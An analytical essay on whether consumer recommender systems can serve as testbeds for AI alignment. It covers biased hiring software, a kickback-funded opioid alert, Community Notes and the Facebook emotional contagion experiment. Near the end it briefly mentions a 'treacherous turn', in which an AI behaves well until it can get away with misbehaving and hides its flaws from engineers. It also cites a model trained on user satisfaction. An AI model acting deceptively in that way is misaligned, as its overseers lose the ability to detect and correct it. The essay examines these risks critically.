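In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built software to score job applicants from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate its products. Amazon started the project in 2014 and trained the models on ten years of applications, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software was unfair to women who applied for technical jobs. The software marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those from graduates of two women's colleges.

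Engineers made the software ignore those words but couldn't rule out the same bias arising in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. People familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters looked at the scores but didn't rely solely on them, while Amazon said that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Harm to any particular applicant is therefore not well documented, although the software's bias is.

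The hiring software treated women badly because it learned from past applications, and its star ratings had little to do with the problem. A score out of 100 would have treated women just as badly, and a company that had never sold anything to consumers would have had the same problem with the same records. The case therefore doesn't clearly show a retailer's methods spreading to hiring, although the stars make it sound that way.

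Amazon found the problem within about a year and stopped. A company that kept using such a tool would have risked being sued, because anti-discrimination law protects rejected job applicants, unlike musicians whom a recommender undervalues. The European Union now classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not most recommenders.

### An advertisement in the doctor's software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies. It brought the business model of a free consumer app into a setting where doctors decide what to prescribe.

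In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted to taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which had paid nearly $1 million for an alert in the software. During appointments, the alert suggested that doctors record how much pain the patient was in, then listed treatments, including extended-release opioids. Prosecutors said the manufacturer's marketing staff had helped design the alert and that it didn't reflect accepted medical standards.

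The alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, and each appearance cost less than half a cent. That is cheap for an advertisement, but a patient who gets an opioid she doesn't need could become addicted or die.

Doctors who saw the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, according to prosecutors. Some of that difference may be because doctors with more patients in pain saw the alert more often, so we can't tell from it how many prescriptions the alert caused. The deal itself is not in dispute, since Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

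This is the strongest of the older cases because the incentive itself carried over, which makes the link more than an analogy. But people wrote the alert and a fixed rule decided when to show it, so this isn't a case of AI going wrong. Software that learned by trial and error which wording led to the most prescriptions could have been more effective and harder to prosecute, since no marketing employee would have had to write anything down.

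The case is also a reason to watch OpenAI's rule against ads near health topics. Practice Fusion's new owner began charging doctors for the software in 2018, but the alert kept running for about another year, which suggests that a company that charges for subscriptions can still be tempted to sell influence.

### Bad proxies with no consumer origin

Higher-stakes fields already used bad proxies before consumer companies arrived. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient would cost.

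Cost is a reasonable proxy if equally sick people receive equally expensive care. In the data, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick they were. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 47% of those referred instead of 18%.

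The mistake of predicting only costs came from health insurance, where predicting costs is normal and useful, rather than from technology companies. Its harm was also measured more clearly than that of the policing or hiring software. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. So a high-stakes field can adopt a bad objective without borrowing it from consumer products, and it can fix the objective quickly once someone measures the right thing.

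Consumer practices can also be illegal in regulated fields. A cereal company can legally pay a supermarket for better shelf placement, but a drug company that pays for better placement in a doctor's software commits a crime if federal health programmes cover the prescriptions. Practice Fusion was punished, but only after the alert had run for about three years.

Some borrowing from consumer products is useful. In 2021 Jonathan Austrian and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, described using A/B testing, which web companies had made routine, to improve the alerts in their own records software. They compared versions of reminders about flu vaccines and about help for patients who smoke. Practice Fusion had sold the same kind of on-screen prompt, but the hospital was trying to find out which reminders worked, and no drug company was paying for the tests.

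## Are consumer products a good place to test alignment methods?

NYU Langone borrowed a testing method from web companies and used it in a hospital. Some researchers have proposed going further by developing alignment methods on recommender systems and then applying them to AI that could do far more damage.

### The 2019 proposal

Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, made this case to effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. They call a recommender aligned if it gives people what they would want with more information and time to think. A user could tell it that she hopes to get fit or see more of her friends, and it would slightly adjust its suggestions to help her.

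They argued that recommenders offer conditions that alignment researchers can't easily create. Researchers often test methods in tiny simulated worlds, whereas recommenders have billions of real users. Those users give plenty of feedback, both careless and careful, about goals as complicated as health and friendship. Intelligence agencies and companies that want a higher ranking constantly attack recommenders, with more resources than any team a company could hire to attack its own product. Researchers would also see results quickly, so they could drop bad ideas early.

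Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the alignment problem for advanced AI, but they could also imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%. That range is too wide for the estimate to add much to the argument, which depends on how similar the two problems are.

They also named three ways the work could make things worse. The first is false confidence, because if feeds become helpful and trustworthy, people may give AI more power over other decisions, even though the methods that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems. The second is dual use, since a company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it. The third is partial alignment, because a feed that filters out anger might hide justified anger, such as anger at the US government's failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. Something like this happened in the Twitter audit, where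 a feed of each user's best-rated tweets was calmer mostly because it left out political opponents.

### What the critics said

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought the post gave little evidence that recommenders do harm. It linked to four sources for its claims: two news articles, one source that seemed to be about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one about phones in general. Shah concluded that nobody had shown recommenders to be harmful, not that they are harmless.

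Someone who isn't fixing a specific problem can't easily tell whether a change will help or hurt. For example, a company might train its feed on people's considered judgments of what they watched. If people disapprove of everything that was merely fun, the feed becomes dull and they leave. Shah also saw no reason for altruists to do better than a company's own staff, unless the company's incentives differ from what is good for people. With feeds, they can differ. The Chinese video platform had no obvious financial reason to care that its bedtime reminders kept people up.

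Shah thought that people who want to align advanced AI should work on it directly. In his view, the central difficulty is that such a system deliberately makes plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. Vendrov answered that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning and can carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah thought most such systems just repeat what has worked. The simulated recommender that polarized its users fits both descriptions, because it followed a three-stage strategy but found it by trial and error on the same few kinds of user.

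Shah's objection applies less to today's chatbots and shopping agents, which do plan. But researchers can study the language models behind them without involving the public, so a consumer product is worth testing on only if it offers something a laboratory can't.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure alignment. The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in a basic sense the system is already aligned. If Netflix instead recommended what people say they want, such as uplifting documentaries, and more of them cancelled, would that mean they had really wanted to cancel? Another commenter suggested a minimal standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. Even this is hard to check, because it requires knowing what their lives would be like without it.

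In a note added to their post in October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon accepted that the evidence of concrete harm is "quite weak and speculative". Vendrov wrote that he had come to agree with this and should have emphasized the harms less. They kept their main argument, which depends more on what researchers could learn from recommenders than on how much damage recommenders do.

### What platforms learned from asking users

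Companies have since tried many of the changes that Vendrov and Nixon hoped for, though usually to keep their users rather than to prepare for advanced AI. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected the results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), drawing on public and leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Many platforms give each item a quality score that is the same for every user, for instance by training a classifier to detect clickbait. Two tests of such scores had opposite results depending on when the company measured them.

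| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality scores for a random group of users | Slightly more activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change based on tests that last one or two weeks. In a test that short, removing Facebook's quality scores would have looked like an improvement, and YouTube's change would have failed. Even the later results measure only activity, so they show that quality was good for business but not that users were better off.

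Five of the seven platforms also used surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so the companies train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still help a ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

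The answers depend heavily on the question, though. People may respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey helped the company justify a decision as well as learn what people wanted.

Letting users adjust their feeds has mostly disappointed, because on most platforms only a few percent of them use such controls. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. An AI system that learned people's preferences from their settings would therefore largely learn the designers' choices.

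Platforms have found it much harder to improve people's general well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions", the change that European parties blamed for more negative campaigning. People with the new ranking reported the same general well-being as those who had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that, as one platform put it, "a narrow scope works". For instance, a platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but raising teenagers' general well-being is quite difficult.

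Vendrov and Nixon co-wrote the 2021 paper in which Stray and colleagues found that companies were fixing problems one at a time. By then, using consumer products as a testbed had mostly produced separate fixes rather than a general method for finding out what people want.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another general method is to promote what people on opposing sides both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes to correct or explain misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which notes everybody sees.

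Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, explain how the algorithm works. It finds the numbers that best predict every rating with this formula:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (note's leaning × rater's leaning)

Suppose 90 right-leaning and 10 left-leaning people rate two notes, giving 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. All the right-leaning raters and none of the left-leaning ones rate note A helpful, while 80% of each group rate note B helpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the first two terms to zero and give right-leaning raters a leaning of 1 and left-leaning raters −1.

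- Note A has 90% approval overall. Its helpfulness is 0.5 and its leaning is 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the right and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the left.
- Note B has 80% approval overall. Its helpfulness is 0.8 and its leaning is 0.

A majority vote would pick note A, but the algorithm puts note B first because it ranks notes by helpfulness alone. It infers people's leanings from their ratings, so nobody has to label them as left or right.

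In X's own A/B test, Community Notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect on whole posts by comparing 6,757 posts that received notes with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Posts got 46.1% fewer reposts than expected after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the expected reposts came before the note.

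Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one team that first estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% and later found no effect on engagement. Notes can also have side effects, such as angrier replies to the misleading post, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

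The method also leaves most disputes unresolved. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data on 1.9 million notes, X displayed only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. In the United States, it displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, but only 6% of notes about presidential candidates and parties. Shah had similarly written under the 2019 post that a feed that rewarded whatever bridges divides might stop showing political news, which nearly always divides people.

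This is a serious limitation during an election. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, searched X for false claims about the November midterms. Only 13 of the posts it found had notes, and NewsGuard put the share of unflagged claims at 93.1%. NewsGuard picked the posts itself, so the figure may not hold for all election falsehoods. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of the system. That version did somewhat better at flagging politicians' posts, but Mantzarlis (2026) writes that its notes "weren't always fact checks".

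Rewarding agreement may also change how people rate. X switched from a majority rule to the current algorithm in February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) found that contributors then split less cleanly into two camps, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference could be due to chance. X changed in other ways during those months, so the new algorithm may not explain all of these changes.

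Vendrov and Nixon were right that a live product would attract attackers. During the 2024 British election, a handful of accounts worked together to remove notes from Conservative politicians' posts, according to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. They appear to have had some success, because a few determined raters can break the agreement a note needs. A laboratory test with paid raters might not have revealed this weakness.

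### Which lessons carry over

We can probably learn more about high-stakes AI from a method's failures in a consumer product than from its successes. A feed has more data than almost any other system, and its engineers can retrain it overnight. If a method can't capture what people want under those conditions, it is unlikely to do so in a hospital that sees a few thousand patients and learns the outcomes years later. This doesn't apply if the method failed because it would have cut the company's revenue, since a hospital might not have that conflict.

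Platforms' lessons about poor objectives should therefore be useful elsewhere. A hospital could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o by using patient satisfaction both to train an assistant and to evaluate it. As Facebook and YouTube found with quality scores, effects can be delayed, so a two-week trial could also make a harmful medical assistant look beneficial, or the reverse.

A method's success in handling frequent, minor errors is only weak evidence that it can handle rare, irreversible ones. Suppose a method lets through one serious error in every 100,000 decisions. A feed that makes a billion recommendations a day would produce 10,000 serious errors daily, giving engineers plenty of examples to learn from. A system that makes 1,000 irreversible decisions a year would have about a 1% chance of a serious error each year, and the first one might be a disaster.

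Testing the second system directly would take too long. If a system makes n independent decisions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the system would have to make 300,000 decisions without a serious error, which would take 300 years. Data from a feed can replace direct testing only if the same things cause errors in both systems. A video feed can't shut down a power station, so even a trillion good recommendations wouldn't show what it would do if it controlled one.

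A feed also has different attackers, who are people outside the system seeking attention or votes. Vendrov and Nixon worried about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system itself behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. A ranking model that overrates clickbait isn't hiding anything, so fixing it doesn't show that engineers could catch a system that hides its flaws. Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes this kind of sudden failure.

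A consumer product is still a sensible early test for methods of collecting and combining human judgments, such as surveys and Community Notes, but it is a poor final test for any system whose first serious mistake can't be undone.

### When the public is the test population

The features that make a consumer product attractive for testing also mean that the people tested usually haven't agreed to it. The best-known example is an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

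The experiment covered 689,003 people. Facebook left some of their friends' positive posts out of one group's feeds and some negative posts out of another's. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Words are an imperfect measure of mood, and the effect was tiny, but the result suggested that a feed could influence how people feel.

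Many users were furious when they found out. The paper stated that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. The journal later printed an expression of concern, warning that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. American rules on research with human subjects didn't bind Facebook because it was a private company. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it.

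The experiment has a reasonable defence. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and it hadn't asked for their consent to that either. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has argued that people object to comparing two policies even when they would accept either one for everyone. In 2019 she and her colleagues found this pattern in a series of surveys. If a company is going to change a feed anyway, a test can show whether the change hurts people, and skipping the test doesn't make the change safer.

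This defence works best when nobody has reason to think one version is worse. Facebook's researchers wanted to know whether a gloomier feed would make people gloomier, so they had to expose some people to the harm they were looking for. An average effect can also hide serious harm to a few. The experiment changed the feeds of roughly 300,000 people. If it seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, perhaps because they were already depressed, the word counts would not have revealed those 30 or so people.

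Facebook's test of its quality scores raises the same problem over a much longer period. The company learned that quality has long-term benefits by giving randomly chosen people less protection from clickbait and spammy websites for two years. Those people bore the harm, while the company and its other users got most of the benefit. If the purpose were to make future AI safer, even more of the benefit would go to other people.

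Researchers can ask for volunteers instead, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. Volunteers may differ from other users, and there are fewer of them, so small effects are harder to detect. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, calls testing on live recommenders costly, risky and "arguably unethical", and proposes simulations as an alternative. In his simulated society, recommending uncooperative neighbours produced the most activity, because dissatisfied people kept asking for new ones. Such a simulation can expose a bad objective before anyone uses it, without harming anyone, but it can't show how real people would react.

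Consent also can't cover everyone a feed affects. A volunteer can agree to see angrier posts for a month, but if she then writes angrier posts herself, her friends will read them without having agreed to take part.
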